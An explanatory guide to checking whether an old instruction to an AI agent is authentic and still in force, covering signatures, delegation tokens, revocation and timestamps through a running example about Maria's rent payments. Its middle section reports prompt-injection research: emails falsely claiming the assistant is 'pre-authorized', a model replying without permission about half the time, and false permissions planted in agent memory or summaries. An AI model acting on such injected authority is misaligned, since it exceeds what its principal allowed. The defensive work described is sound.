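# Checking whether an old human instruction is authentic and still in force: a guide for AI systems

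## What has to be checked before an AI system acts on an old instruction

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that can take actions such as sending messages, paying bills, and changing or deleting files. The person it acts for is its principal. Most of a principal's requests are completed within minutes, but a standing instruction lasts longer because its author expects the agent to follow it repeatedly, or at a later date, without being told again. Before acting on a standing instruction, the agent or the software around it has to establish that the instruction is authentic (the named author gave it, and nobody has altered it since) and still in force (it has not expired or been ended by its author, a later instruction or the law). Banks, hospitals and executors have long faced the same problem with paper documents, but agents work with digital text, which anyone can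 copy or rewrite very easily.

Suppose a woman named Maria gives her AI assistant access to her bank account, papers and private files, along with three instructions: pay her brother's rent of $900 a month, never sell the family house, and delete her diaries when she dies. Over ten years, the assistant would make 120 rent payments totaling $108,000. It would have to refuse any proposal to sell the house, but would have nothing to do until someone made one. It would delete the diaries only once, but nobody could undo the deletion, and Maria could no longer confirm that she wanted it.

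Ten years later, the assistant runs on a different model from the one Maria first spoke to. Its only record of that conversation is a few lines in its agent memory, the notes an agent keeps between sessions and acts on later. Then, within one month, the landlord writes that the rent has gone up to $1,150, the assistant gets a request from Maria's account to put the house on the market, and a cousin emails to say that Maria has died. Any of these may be true, though the last two are hard to reconcile.

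### Four questions

Whether an old instruction is valid depends on four questions, and the answer can be yes to some and no to others. Did Maria give the instruction? Did she have the right to give it? Is it still in force? Does it cover the present case?

Suppose good records prove that Maria did type the words about the house. She owns it in equal shares with her sister, who wants to sell her own half. The instruction is authentic, but Maria has no authority over her sister's half, meaning no right to have her instruction about it followed.

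The rent money is Maria's own, so she had the authority to tell the assistant to pay it. In the sixth year her brother found a better job, and at the end of that year Maria wrote to the assistant that it could stop paying. Her original instruction was genuine, but it has not been in force for four years. If her message went to an address that the assistant no longer reads, the assistant has since paid out $43,200 against her wishes.

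Suppose instead that there was no such message and the rent instruction is still in force. The brother buys a flat and asks the assistant to send the $900 towards his mortgage. Maria might well agree, but nobody has asked her, and she authorised the money for rent.

Security engineers already separate some of this. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, distinguish authentication, which confirms who someone is, from authorization, which settles what that person or program may do. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, put the gap between the two as a failure of logical implication:

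AuthN(A) ⇏ AuthZ(q)

According to the paper, proving an agent's identity does not establish that its request is permitted, and neither does proving that a principal delegated a power to it. In its scheme, a request has seven parts: the agent's identity, the action, the thing acted on, the context, the version of the policy that applies, a number used only once, and a time. A payment of $1,150 is therefore a different request from a payment of $900 and needs its own evidence. The prototype's proofs are tied to the agent, the planned action, the one-time number and the time, but not yet to the context or the policy version, which are the parts most likely to have changed since a ten-year-old instruction was given.

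*Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture, is stricter. It says an approval covers one exact effect in one exact state of affairs, and its slides list the idea that an approval "stays valid until it is used" as a common misunderstanding. Applied literally, this would rule out standing instructions, since Maria would have to approve all 120 payments one by one. But the slides also advise builders to recheck the preconditions at the moment of execution, and that advice does apply to standing instructions. Maria doesn't need to repeat her instruction every month, but the assistant has to check every month that it is still in force and still fits the circumstances.

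How well it can do so depends partly on the instruction's wording. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example "Handle my travel", which sets no spending limit and doesn't specify whether a non-refundable ticket is acceptable. The paper concludes that software should translate such requests into explicit limits on resources, operations, amounts and time. Maria's rent instruction is better than most because it names a sum and a purpose, but it has no end date and doesn't mention rent increases.

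### What a digital signature proves

The first question is whether Maria gave the instruction, and the best cryptographic evidence is a digital signature. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes for federal agencies, describes the method. Each signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which can go to anyone. A hash function condenses a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, and nobody can feasibly find two messages with the same hash. To sign the instruction, Maria's device combines its hash with her private key. To verify the signature, the recipient recomputes the hash from the message and checks it against the signature using Maria's public key.

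Small numbers can illustrate RSA, one of the three methods that NIST approves. Suppose the public key is the pair (33, 3), the private key is 7, and the rent instruction hashes to 4. Maria's device raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The recipient raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder, 4, matches the hash. If someone has changed $900 to $9,000, the altered message hashes to a different number, say 5, and the test fails. Real RSA pads the hash first. It also replaces 33 with a number hundreds of digits long, because anyone who can find that number's prime factors (here 3 and 11) can work out the private key.

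This arithmetic does not include the signer's name. The name comes from a certificate, which is a statement, signed by a trusted body called a certification authority, that a given public key belongs to a given person. NIST therefore distinguishes verifying a signature, which is only the arithmetic, from validating it, which also requires assurance that the public key is mathematically sound, that the claimed signer owns it, and that this person possesses the matching private key. NIST points out in its standard that without proof of ownership, anyone with a working key pair could sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. When the assistant uses a certificate, it relies on the certification authority to have checked Maria's identity carefully.

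A valid signature proves that someone or something with the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not who or what it was. A thief may have copied the key, or Maria may have shared it with her brother. NIST notes that if another party generates a key pair, the owner has to trust that party not to impersonate them, and the company behind Maria's assistant may well have generated hers. If the assistant can sign with Maria's key, a signed instruction in its files doesn't show which of the two signed it.

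The signature also doesn't prove when the instruction was signed. Barker (2009), in *Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness*, explains that a signing time written into the message gives no assurance unless there is reason to trust the clock that supplied it, because the signer can write any date. NIST (2025) proposed withdrawing Barker's document because outside standards bodies had produced more relevant ones, and withdrew it that July, but the point about dates still holds.

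It is harder to check what Maria intended. Her brother may have pressured her to sign, or a compromised computer may have shown her one text and signed another. She may also have changed her mind the next day. Cryptographers say signatures provide non-repudiation, meaning that the signer cannot easily deny having signed. But Maria can admit that she signed the rent instruction and still withdraw it, and the old signature will continue to pass the test. It will also pass if someone presents the same signed message twice in one month, which is why Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández have the checking software keep a list of used one-time numbers and reject requests outside a set period. Neither safeguard fits a standing instruction neatly, because Maria wants hers used repeatedly for years. It would have to authorise each month's payment only once.

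### How an instruction reaches the agent

Few instructions to AI assistants are signed. Maria may type her wishes in a chat, and the assistant may find them years later in its memory. Another agent, perhaps her accountant's, may report that she wants the house sold. Or a program may present a delegation token, a signed record of who allowed which agent to do what, and until when. Only the token has a proof attached, and the proof helps only if software checks it. The language model receives all these instructions as text in one long input, and an impostor's sentence can be identical to one Maria wrote.

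AI developers respond by labelling text by the channel it came through. OpenAI trains its models to rank system messages above developer messages, developer messages above user messages, and user messages above the output of tools such as web search. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave, likewise assigns each instruction a level of authority. This settles many conflicts, but it doesn't establish who wrote a message. Anyone using Maria's unlocked laptop writes in the user channel and has a user's full authority.

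The software that runs the model can do more, because it keeps track of where each piece of text came from. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reduces the check to finding which inputs caused an action and where they came from. In its example, a user asks an agent to order the ingredients for dinner, and the recipe page contains a line telling the agent which payment card to use. That line came from a website, which has no authority over the user's cards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets the rule that an agent should not take a consequential action on its own when the instruction comes from content it retrieved. Under that rule, the cousin's email would not be enough for the assistant to delete the diaries on its own.

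The rule has a drawback, because retrieved content is sometimes true. The landlord's email is retrieved content, and the rent may really have gone up. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, raise this objection to the usual defences against prompt injection, the planting of instructions in material that an agent reads. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed only in one clause, which in one version claimed an authority that the other did not, for instance that the assistant "has been pre-authorized" to reply. Two of Meta's injection detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. They also tested what an agent would do when its user had asked only for a summary, so that it should have sent nothing. LLaMA-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024,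 replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and to 49.8% of those that did not. The false claim raised the reply rate by only about four percentage points. The larger fault was that the model often replied without permission, whether or not the email claimed to give it.

Better models may fix that fault, but they will not fix the one in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's more general argument, which they call informal. An attacker can falsely claim any approval that would make an action proper. If an agent accepts such claims, it will sometimes obey the attacker, and if it rejects them, it will sometimes ignore a real approval. Even a more intelligent agent cannot tell a real approval from a false one when the two emails are identical. The argument assumes, though, that the agent has no way to check the claim. Outside evidence can provide one, such as a signature, a record of permissions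 that the sender cannot edit, or a call to Maria on a number that the assistant already had.

### Why delay makes each question harder

Whether Maria gave the instruction ten years ago cannot change, but the evidence that she did weakens over time. NIST reviews its digital signature standard every five years, and the 2023 edition allows DSA, an older method, only for verifying existing signatures. NIST also does not expect the methods in that edition to withstand a large quantum computer. Anyone who can work out Maria's old private key can sign a new instruction and date it ten years back.

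Memory decays differently, because the agent itself rewrites it. When an agent condenses a long record, the summary can include a permission that the original lacked. A few rounds of condensing could turn "Maria would rather keep the house" into "never sell the house", and many rounds can happen in ten years. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examines agents' handover notes for sentences that present an action as approved when the permissions on record forbid it, omit it or still require a confirmation. Even people do not always agree on which sentences do this. One human reader's first labels matched the author's on 26 of 29 items. An outsider can also plant a false permission in an agent's memory, and *The Troy Moment* (2026), drawing on work by Cerruti and colleagues, notes that the agent may later act on it as if it were legitimate.

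Other people can also gain access to an account. Phone companies reassign old numbers, families share passwords, and a person who takes over Maria's email can often reset the passwords to her other accounts. The message asking to sell the house came from her account, but after ten years that is weaker evidence of who sent it than it was in the first week.

The answers to the other three questions can themselves change. Maria may have owned the whole house when she gave the instruction and since put it into a trust. She may have withdrawn the rent instruction in a conversation that no surviving note records, and an assistant that has heard nothing for years cannot tell whether she is still content with the instruction or a message was lost. Illness, a quarrel with her brother or age may have changed what she wants, and she may not have thought to tell anyone. What her words refer to can change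 too. When she asked for her diaries to be deleted at her death, they were a folder of text files. Ten years later they include voice recordings and a journal she keeps with her brother, half of which is his. Her death ordinarily ends an agent's authority, and nobody can then ask her whether she meant to include the shared journal.

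## Recording an instruction so that it can be checked and withdrawn later

Maria's rent instruction has no end date, no rule for rent increases, and no way for her to withdraw it if she loses access to her account. She could have settled all three in a few minutes on the day she gave it, while she was there to answer questions.

### What the record has to contain

In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a record that their company, ChainIT, designed for payments by AI agents. Each grant of authority has an entry that nobody can edit afterwards. The entry names the person who gave the authority and the agent that received it, and lists the purpose, the permitted payees, the limits on each payment and on the total, and the period covered. It also states when a human must give approval, whether the agent may pass the authority on, and the conditions for withdrawing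 it before its planned end (revocation). The entry proves that someone granted the authority, but the software must look up the grant's current status at the moment of payment to find out whether it is still in force.

A ten-year instruction needs two further entries, one of which states what silence means. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for monitoring AI agents, does this by having each agent declare how often it will send a signal and having the server mark the agent as unreachable after 2.5 intervals without one. The margin allows for one lost signal and some network delay. The rule exists because a failed agent can't report its own failure, and a person who has fallen ill may be unable to report that either. But 2.5 intervals would be too long if the assistant checked in with Maria once a year, because it would pay out $27,000 over 30 months before her silence had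 any effect.

The other entry covers succession, both for the software and for Maria. Her provider may close, and she may become unable to answer questions about the rent. With these additions, the rent instruction might look like this:

| Entry | Maria's rent instruction |
|---|---|
| Author | Maria, who signs with the key on her phone |
| Agent | The assistant on her account |
| Her words | "Pay my brother's rent of $900 a month" |
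| Scope | One payment a month, at most $900, to the landlord's account, for the flat her brother rents |
| Conditions | He still lives there. If the rent changes, pay $900 and ask Maria about the rest |
| Start | 1 January 2027 |
| Review | Every 1 December, the assistant asks Maria whether to continue |
| End | 31 December 2036, or when her brother moves out |
| Version | 1. Later versions replace it, and the assistant keeps the old ones |
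| Who may withdraw it | Maria |
| Who may pause it | Maria's sister, for up to 14 days |
| Silence | If Maria hasn't answered the review by 31 January, tell her brother and sister, make two more payments, then pause |
| Who takes over | Any assistant that Maria registers as a replacement. If Maria can't act, whoever holds her power of attorney |

This would have solved several of the earlier problems. The assistant would have kept paying $900 when the landlord asked for $1,150, and it would have refused to put the money towards a mortgage. In the version where Maria's withdrawal at the end of the sixth year went to a dead address, the next December review would have caught the mistake, and she would have lost at most twelve payments, or $10,800, instead of $43,200.

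A review date prompts a check on whether an instruction should still apply, while an end date cancels the instruction even if nobody does anything. An end date is therefore a good safeguard for an instruction to spend money. It would be dangerous for "never sell the house", because the prohibition would lapse without anyone noticing and the assistant could then act on a request to sell. That instruction needs regular reviews and no end date.

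### Tokens for the user, the agent and the delegation

Maria's bank can't see the assistant's files, so it needs its own evidence. South and colleagues propose providing it by extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people sign in to one service with an account from another or give a calendar app access to their airline bookings.

Maria first logs in to an OpenID provider, a company that vouches for its users' identities, and the provider issues an ID token that describes her. She then registers her assistant with the provider, which issues an agent-ID token. This token contains an identifier for the assistant and can describe its capabilities and limitations. Maria then signs a delegation token, which authorises the assistant to act for her. The delegation token refers to the other two, for instance by their hashes, so nobody can attach it to a different person or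 agent. It contains the scope, an expiry time and an address where the bank can check whether Maria has revoked it. When the assistant presents the tokens, the bank verifies the signatures, follows the references, checks the expiry time and revocation status, and confirms that the payment is within the scope.

If the agent's model changes during the ten years, the effect on Maria's delegation depends on what the agent-ID token contains. If the token describes the model, the new model gets a new token with a new hash, which no longer matches the delegation. Maria has to sign again, which is a nuisance but gives her a reason to review the instruction. If the token contains only a permanent account number, the delegation stays valid after every upgrade, so her signature authorises software that didn't exist when she signed.

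If Maria gave the assistant her password, which would be simpler, the bank's records would show the assistant's payments as her own, and she couldn't end its access without changing the password for herself too. Many agents do act in ways that services can't distinguish from the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, argues that delegation should replace this kind of impersonation.

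The scope has to be in a form that ordinary software can enforce. South and colleagues consider plain language too ambiguous as the only control, so they have a language model translate the user's words into structured rules, which the user reviews before they take effect. Maria's instruction "Pay my brother's rent" becomes a payee, an amount and a frequency. They acknowledge that users may miss errors in the translation and that attackers may manipulate the model during it. They also warn of contextual drift, where an old instruction no longer fits changed circumstances. If the landlord moves to another bank, the rule with the old account number will block the rent payment, even though Maria's instruction still covers it.

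### Recording each step when agents pass work on

Maria's assistant may hand the payment to a bookkeeping agent, which hands it to an agent at the bank. Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, describes the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, which keeps the whole sequence in one token. The token starts with Maria's identity, her stated intent and its limits, an expiry time and the identifier of the current session. A root signature, s₀, covers all of this. Each agent then adds a hop, which is a numbered entry with its name, the time and a summary of what it intends to do. The signature on hop n covers the root signature and every earlier hop along with its signature:

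sₙ = Sign(s₀, h₁, s₁, …, hₙ₋₁, sₙ₋₁, hₙ)

Altering the assistant's hop invalidates its signature and all the later ones, because those also cover that hop. Removing the bookkeeping agent's hop from the middle leaves a gap in the numbering. However, these checks don't detect the deletion of the last hop, because every remaining signature is still valid and the numbering has no gap.

The recipient checks the protocol version, the expiry time, the root signature, the numbering of the hops, each hop's signature, the maximum number of hops and the session. None of these checks needs a network connection, and according to Dalugoda, checking a ten-hop chain takes under two milliseconds.

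The first version signs every hop with the issuer's key, although Dalugoda plans separate keys for the agents. The bookkeeping agent's hop therefore shows that the issuer recorded a step under that agent's name, but doesn't prove that the agent took it. The protocol also records the scope without enforcing it, so a token for rent would pass all seven checks even if an agent attached it to a car purchase.

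It also suits short tasks better than standing instructions. Tokens last 24 hours by default and work only in the session the issuer created them for. Dalugoda relies on these short lifetimes instead of a revocation registry. To cover ten years, Maria's instruction would need about 3,650 daily tokens, each linked to the one before. She won't sign one every morning, and if software signs for her, the tokens are mainly evidence that the software was still running.

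Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates for shopping. A buyer who is present signs a cart mandate for exact goods at an exact price. A buyer who wants the agent to buy something later signs an intent mandate with limits such as a maximum price and an expiry date. Maria's rent instruction is closer to an intent mandate, since she has to sign it before the details of most payments exist.

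Few agents have used any of these methods. Dalugoda cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, in which only one of 30 agents, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and found few documented deployments that reliably trace each consequential action to a human, keep it within what that human delegated, and let the human contest it afterwards.

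### The intent gap

Even a perfect set of tokens shows only that someone used a key associated with Maria to delegate certain powers to the assistant. It doesn't show that Maria meant the assistant to take this particular action. This difference is the intent gap, and it can arise at several points.

An instruction can lose its limits when a system translates it into a credential. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to one person, Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential for sending mail in general. The mail service would accept this credential and let the agent send anything to anyone. Zhou and Zhang propose requiring that, across the whole system, the credentials and checks allow only effects that the approved policy allows. If Maria's bank receives a token for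 "payments up to $900 a month", with no payee or purpose, the system fails this requirement, and her brother's mortgage payment would go through.

A correct translation still can't anticipate everything. Suppose that in March the brother has already paid the rent himself. The assistant's payment would be within scope, because the payee, amount and month are right, but Maria wouldn't want it. An attacker can also exploit this gap between scope and intent. Dalugoda concedes that if an injected instruction leads a legitimate agent to record a real hop with a misleading summary, the protocol can't detect the deception.

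One option is to ask the person to approve each action. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes hardware-held keys for agents and combines mandates signed by a human with human approval of individual actions, which can come from a different device. Blackburn and colleagues tie each approval to a hash of the exact transaction, including the payee and the amount, so that nobody can show Maria one payment and execute another. This would work well for selling the house, but the rent would require 120 requests. South and colleagues point out that people who get frequent requests start approving them without reading, and an approval Maria gave that way would be weak evidence that she agreed to the payment. It makes more sense to ask her only about rare or irreversible actions, and to rely on tight limits and a yearly review for the rent.

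### How long a withdrawn permission survives

Suppose Maria withdraws the rent instruction at the end of the sixth year, and this time her message reaches the issuer, the service that supplies the assistant's tokens. The bank still has to learn that a token it accepted yesterday is no longer valid.

The issuer can publish a revocation list, which the bank downloads at regular intervals. Alternatively, the bank can ask the issuer about the token before each payment. This gives the most current answer, but it needs a working connection, and someone has to decide beforehand whether the bank should pay when the issuer doesn't reply. The issuer also learns about every payment. A third option is for the issuer to make tokens expire quickly, so that it can withdraw one by refusing the next renewal.

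A bank that uses both expiry and a list stops accepting the token as soon as either one takes effect. Call the token's life L, the time between list downloads R, and the delay before a withdrawal appears on the list d. In the worst case the issuer supplied a new token just before Maria's withdrawal, and it has L left to run. The bank may also have downloaded the list just before the withdrawal appeared on it, in which case it learns of the withdrawal after R + d. The permission therefore survives for at most

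S = min(L, R + d)

| Token life (L) | List refresh (R) | Delay (d) | Longest survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | No list | – | Until the token expires |
| 10 years | 24 hours | 10 minutes | 24 hours 10 minutes |
| 1 hour | 24 hours | 10 minutes | 1 hour |
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 6 minutes |

With a ten-year token and no list, Maria's withdrawal would have no effect at the bank for the token's remaining four years. Cutting the token's life to an hour would protect her more than adding a daily list. The formula assumes that the issuer stops renewing at once, that the clocks agree, and that the bank refuses to work from an outdated list. It also counts only from when the issuer records the withdrawal, so if Maria's message sits unread in an old inbox, the issuer will keep renewing even five-minute tokens.

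The harm an agent can do in the window depends on its speed. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulates revocation among AI agents. In one scenario, an agent makes 100 calls per time step under a permission that lasts 60 steps, so it could make up to 6,000 calls after a withdrawal. Even if the withdrawal is sent immediately, agents keep working until the message arrives. The rent assistant acts only once a month, so a payment would fall within a one-hour window about one time in 730. Speed matters less for the diaries, because a single deletion in the window would do all the damage.

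*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a way to shorten the delay before a withdrawal takes effect, without a list or a live check. A parent agent signs a small message, called a heartbeat, every ten seconds. The agents working under it must include a recent heartbeat in every request, and the recipient rejects any request whose heartbeat is too old. Once the parent stops signing heartbeats, everything beneath it loses access within 40 seconds, apart from small clock errors, and no withdrawal message has to reach anyone. With one-hour OAuth tokens, the wait can be 90 times as long. However, the recipient can't distinguish a revoked parent from a broken connection, so it refuses requests in both cases. A thief who copies the parent's signing key can also keep the heartbeats going, so Deochake puts the key in secure hardware.

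A ten-year instruction that runs on one-hour tokens needs about 87,600 of them (10 × 365 × 24). At each renewal, the software can check whether Maria has withdrawn the instruction, whether a review is overdue and whether her brother still rents the flat. If it only checks that her account is open, it won't learn whether the instruction still applies. OAuth's designers wanted access to continue while the user is away, and an issuer that follows this pattern can keep renewing tokens long after Maria has forgotten the instruction.

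The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes five-minute tokens that an agent can renew a limited number of times, with the same scope or a narrower one. If Maria's hourly tokens had a limit of 8,760 renewals, they would run out after a year, and the issuer would need her answer to the December review before starting another series. Alternatively, the issuer could issue a token only when the assistant has a payment to make. It would then issue 120 tokens over the ten years and could do a much fuller check before each one. Either way, Maria's signature on the original record has to remain verifiable for the whole ten years, which brings its own difficulties.

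### Withdrawing authority across a chain of agents

Withdrawing permission is more complicated when several people have authorised the same agent. Maria and her sister both let their accountant's agent read the documents about the house, and that agent has given access to a tax agent at another firm. If Maria withdraws her permission and the software cuts off both agents, her sister loses a service she still wants. If only Maria had given permission, both agents should lose access, but the accountant's firm might cut off its own agent and miss the tax agent.

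Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define which agents should lose access:

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

Here G is the network of delegations, e is the withdrawn delegation, and reach(G) is the set of agents connected to an original source of authority by an unbroken path of delegations. The backslash means "except". The agents that lose access are those that had a path before the withdrawal but have none after it. In the example, neither agent loses access, because both still have a path from the sister.

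When several withdrawals happen at once, the software has to remove all the withdrawn delegations before it checks who still has a path. If both sisters withdraw at once and the software checks each withdrawal separately, it finds each time that the other sister's path remains, so it revokes nothing. Liu and colleagues sampled almost 40,000 sets of withdrawals in random networks with shared agents. In about 21% of the sets, checking withdrawals separately left at least one agent with access that it should have lost.

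They also replayed withdrawals on records of 500 runs of LangGraph, a framework for building systems of agents. In 320 cases the agent had a second valid source of authority. Cutting off everything below the withdrawn delegation wrongly removed the agent in all of these cases, while their rule always kept it. In 880 other tests the loss of authority should have crossed from one organisation to another, and a revocation confined to the first organisation was incomplete every time. The researchers set up the workloads, so the figures compare the methods but don't show how often such cases arise in practice.

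The rule assumes that permission from any one source is enough. That works for reading documents, but selling the house needs both sisters' consent. If Maria withdrew hers, the agent would still be authorised to sell under the rule, because her sister's permission would remain. Liu and colleagues note that joint approval requires a different rule. A record therefore has to specify whether any one authoriser is enough or all must agree, and which permission came from which. In a test case from *ResidualAuth* (2026), revoking one grant also disables another that depended on it, but two remaining grants keep the agent authorised. A list of current permissions wouldn't contain enough information to work that out.

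### Why a received withdrawal can leave work running

VERA determines who should lose access and leaves other software to send out the withdrawal. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides a withdrawal into six stages. The issuer records it and queues it for sending. A receiver acknowledges it and then stores it. The gateways, which are the programs that let an agent's requests through to its tools, then start to refuse them. Only at the last stage can an observer confirm that no further effects occurred during a set period.

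To test what happens when a withdrawal fails partway through, the researchers set up two receivers with four gateways each and cut one receiver off from its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored every withdrawal, but its gateways let through all 112 calls they received, out of 225 in total, and every one took effect. The proportion reflects how the researchers divided the calls, not how often such failures happen. In a second experiment, an AI agent chose its own next steps. When the gateways enforced the withdrawal, the agent made 31 more calls and all of them failed. When they didn't, it made 344 more calls, which produced 145 changes to files and databases. If an app shows Maria "permission withdrawn" as soon as a receiver stores her request, the message may be wrong, because the assistant may still be able to act.

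A withdrawal may also fail to stop work that a service has already accepted, because that work may never pass a gateway again. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that queues a job and makes a reservation with an outside provider. Its operator then successfully cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the program exit, but the queued job still runs. Maria could have the same problem at her bank. If the assistant schedules January's rent on 28 December and she withdraws the instruction on the 30th, the bank already has the order and no longer needs the token.

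Zhu and Wang's solution gives each period of authority a number. A withdrawal retires the current number, so nobody can issue new permissions under it. Every service that could still produce an effect then installs a barrier against work with the old number and accounts for the work it accepted earlier. In their tests, a scheduled job still took effect after cancellation alone, and after the number was retired without barriers. Retiring the number and installing barriers together stopped it. The system reports the old authority as finished, still active, or unknown, and never treats a timeout as success. If a bank can't report its pending orders, for example, the answer stays unknown.

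How much a revocation can stop depends on how far the work has gone. Zhou and Zhang observe that revocation can block future access to data, but a request the agent has already submitted can be stopped only with the help of the service handling it. Nobody can recall information that a recipient already has. Revocation also doesn't show whether a payment went through if its confirmation never came. To handle that case safely, the bank needs an identifier that stays the same across attempts, such as "rent, January 2033", so that it can recognise a second request for the same month and pay only once. The identifier also allows one signature on a standing instruction to cover 120 payments without covering two in the same month.

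When Maria withdraws the instruction, the assistant should tell her more than "done". For example, it could say that it won't schedule any more payments, that January's payment is already with the bank, and that it has asked the bank to cancel that payment and is waiting for an answer.

### Whether stopping should need less proof than starting

It seems natural to accept weaker proof for a request to stop. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design for agents that carry on after their owner's death, has a strong version of this idea. Anyone who claims that the owner has died must put down a deposit, supply evidence and wait while others have a chance to object. A single message from the owner cancels the claim and the claimant loses the deposit, but the message must be authenticated. VERA is also strict about who can withdraw an instruction, and its software rejected all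 500 test withdrawals from people without the right to make them.

That strictness causes trouble when a thief steals Maria's phone, which holds her signing key. The thief can sign payments, and Maria can no longer sign a request to withdraw her instruction. If the assistant accepts only signed requests to stop, the thief has more control over it than she does. People often need to stop an agent because something has gone wrong with the usual way of proving who they are.

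But forged requests to stop can do serious harm. A landlord who wants the brother out could write in Maria's name to end the payments, then evict him for not paying. An attacker could send such a message every month. With heartbeats, the attacker wouldn't need to forge a message, because blocking the connection has the same effect as a revocation. Deochake treats refusal as the safe outcome and uses grace periods and several delivery routes to reduce false refusals. Refusing is usually safe when an agent wants to change a company's software, but not when someone's home depends on the payment.

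A rough calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Let q be the probability that a request to stop is genuine, A the harm from ignoring a genuine one, and B the harm from obeying a false one. Obeying does less expected harm when

q > B / (A + B)

Suppose ignoring Maria would cost her one unwanted payment of $900, and pausing for a few days would cost a $50 late fee. The assistant should then pause if the request has more than about a 5% chance of being genuine. If obeying means ending the payments permanently, and her brother would lose a home that costs $10,000 to replace, the threshold rises to about 92%. The same message can therefore justify a short pause but be far too uncertain to justify ending the payments.

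This is a reason to match the response to the strength of the proof. If a withdrawal request is unsigned but plausible, the assistant could pause the payments for a few days while it contacts Maria through a channel already on file. It would end the instruction only if the request came with full proof. If Maria says the message was false, the assistant should resume the payments at once and ask for stronger proof the next time a request comes from the same source. To allow for a stolen phone, the record can name a second way to withdraw the instruction and let Maria's sister impose a pause that expires automatically.

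The lower standard should apply only when a request reduces what the agent can do. Withdrawing an instruction never to sell the house removes a protection and would allow a sale, so it needs as much proof as a new instruction to sell. Likewise, a request to stop sending Maria alerts about large payments needs as much proof as a new instruction to pay. The assistant can safely accept a request to keep the diaries after all on much weaker evidence, because it can still delete them later if the request turns out to be false.

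## Checking a signature years after it was made

Maria's instruction never to sell the house has no end date, so the assistant may have to check her signature long after she signed it. The mathematical check will still work, but by then her certificate will have expired, and the company that issued it may have closed. Somebody may also have copied her private key or found a way to calculate it from the public one.

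### Two signatures that both pass

Suppose Maria signs the instruction in March 2027 with the key on her phone. The assistant first needs to rely on it in 2040, when a buyer makes an offer for the house.

| Year | Event | Effect on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Maria signs "Never sell the house" | The signature passes and her certificate is current |
| 2029 | Her certificate ends. She buys a new phone, makes a new key and leaves the old phone in a drawer | Nobody vouches for the old key any longer |
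| 2031 | A burglar takes the old phone and signs "You may sell the house after all", dated May 2028 | A second signature passes the same test |
| 2036 | The certification authority closes | Nobody can answer questions about the old certificate |
| 2040 | The assistant finds both documents | Both signatures still pass |

The two files don't show which one is the forgery. In the earlier RSA example, the hash 4 gives the signature 16 whether Maria signs it in 2027 or the burglar does in 2031. The written date doesn't help, because the burglar chose a date when the certificate was still valid. A revocation list probably wouldn't help either. Certification authorities often drop expired certificates from their lists, and Maria may never have reported the theft of a phone she no longer used.

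She could have prevented the forgery by destroying the old private key in 2029. Anyone could still have checked her old signatures, because that requires only the public key. *A Forward-Secure Digital Signature Scheme* (Bellare and Miner, 1999) describes a way to do this automatically. At the end of each period, the device calculates a new private key from the current one and erases the current one. The calculation can't be reversed, and the public key stays the same. A burglar who took such a phone in 2031 could sign for 2031 but not for 2028. Few phones or certification authorities support schemes like this, so the usual remedy is independent evidence of the date.

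### What a trusted timestamp adds

A trusted timestamp is a third party's signed proof that some data existed at a given time. RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, describes how to get one. Maria's phone hashes her signature and sends the hash to a timestamping authority. The authority adds the time from its own clock and a serial number, signs the result and sends it back. The hash doesn't reveal the instruction, so the authority never sees it.

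The timestamp has to cover the signature as well as the text. If Maria had timestamped only an unsigned draft, the burglar could sign that draft in 2031 and present it with its real timestamp from 2027.

Let s be the time on the timestamp, e the end of the certificate, and c the first moment at which anyone else could have used the key. The assistant can attribute the signature to Maria if

s < min(e, c)

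Her own document has a timestamp from March 2027, which is earlier than both 2029 and 2031. The burglar can't get a timestamp dated before 2031, so the forged document either has none or has one from after the certificate ended. The assistant can therefore reject the forgery without learning about the burglary. This is a good reason for certificates to expire even when nothing has gone wrong.

Failing the test doesn't prove forgery, because Maria's real instruction would also fail if she had never timestamped it. A false document would pass if the burglar had taken the phone and timestamped the document in 2028, unless someone had recorded the theft. And c can be much earlier than anyone realises. Trail of Bits' *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials* (2026) describes how researchers recovered 603 RSA private keys from public keys in internet scans. They traced one pattern of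 weakness to a file-transfer program that had generated faulty keys between December 2016 and December 2023. For those keys, c is the day the program made them, so a timestamp from any later date doesn't prove who signed.

A timestamp also shows only the latest date on which a signature could have been made. To show that she signed no earlier than March 2027, Maria could include in the signed text something nobody could have predicted, such as closing share prices from that month.

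### Making timestamps hard to backdate

The timestamping authority could lie about the time or have its key stolen. RFC 3161 suggests getting timestamps from two authorities, or keeping an audit trail of every timestamp an authority has issued.

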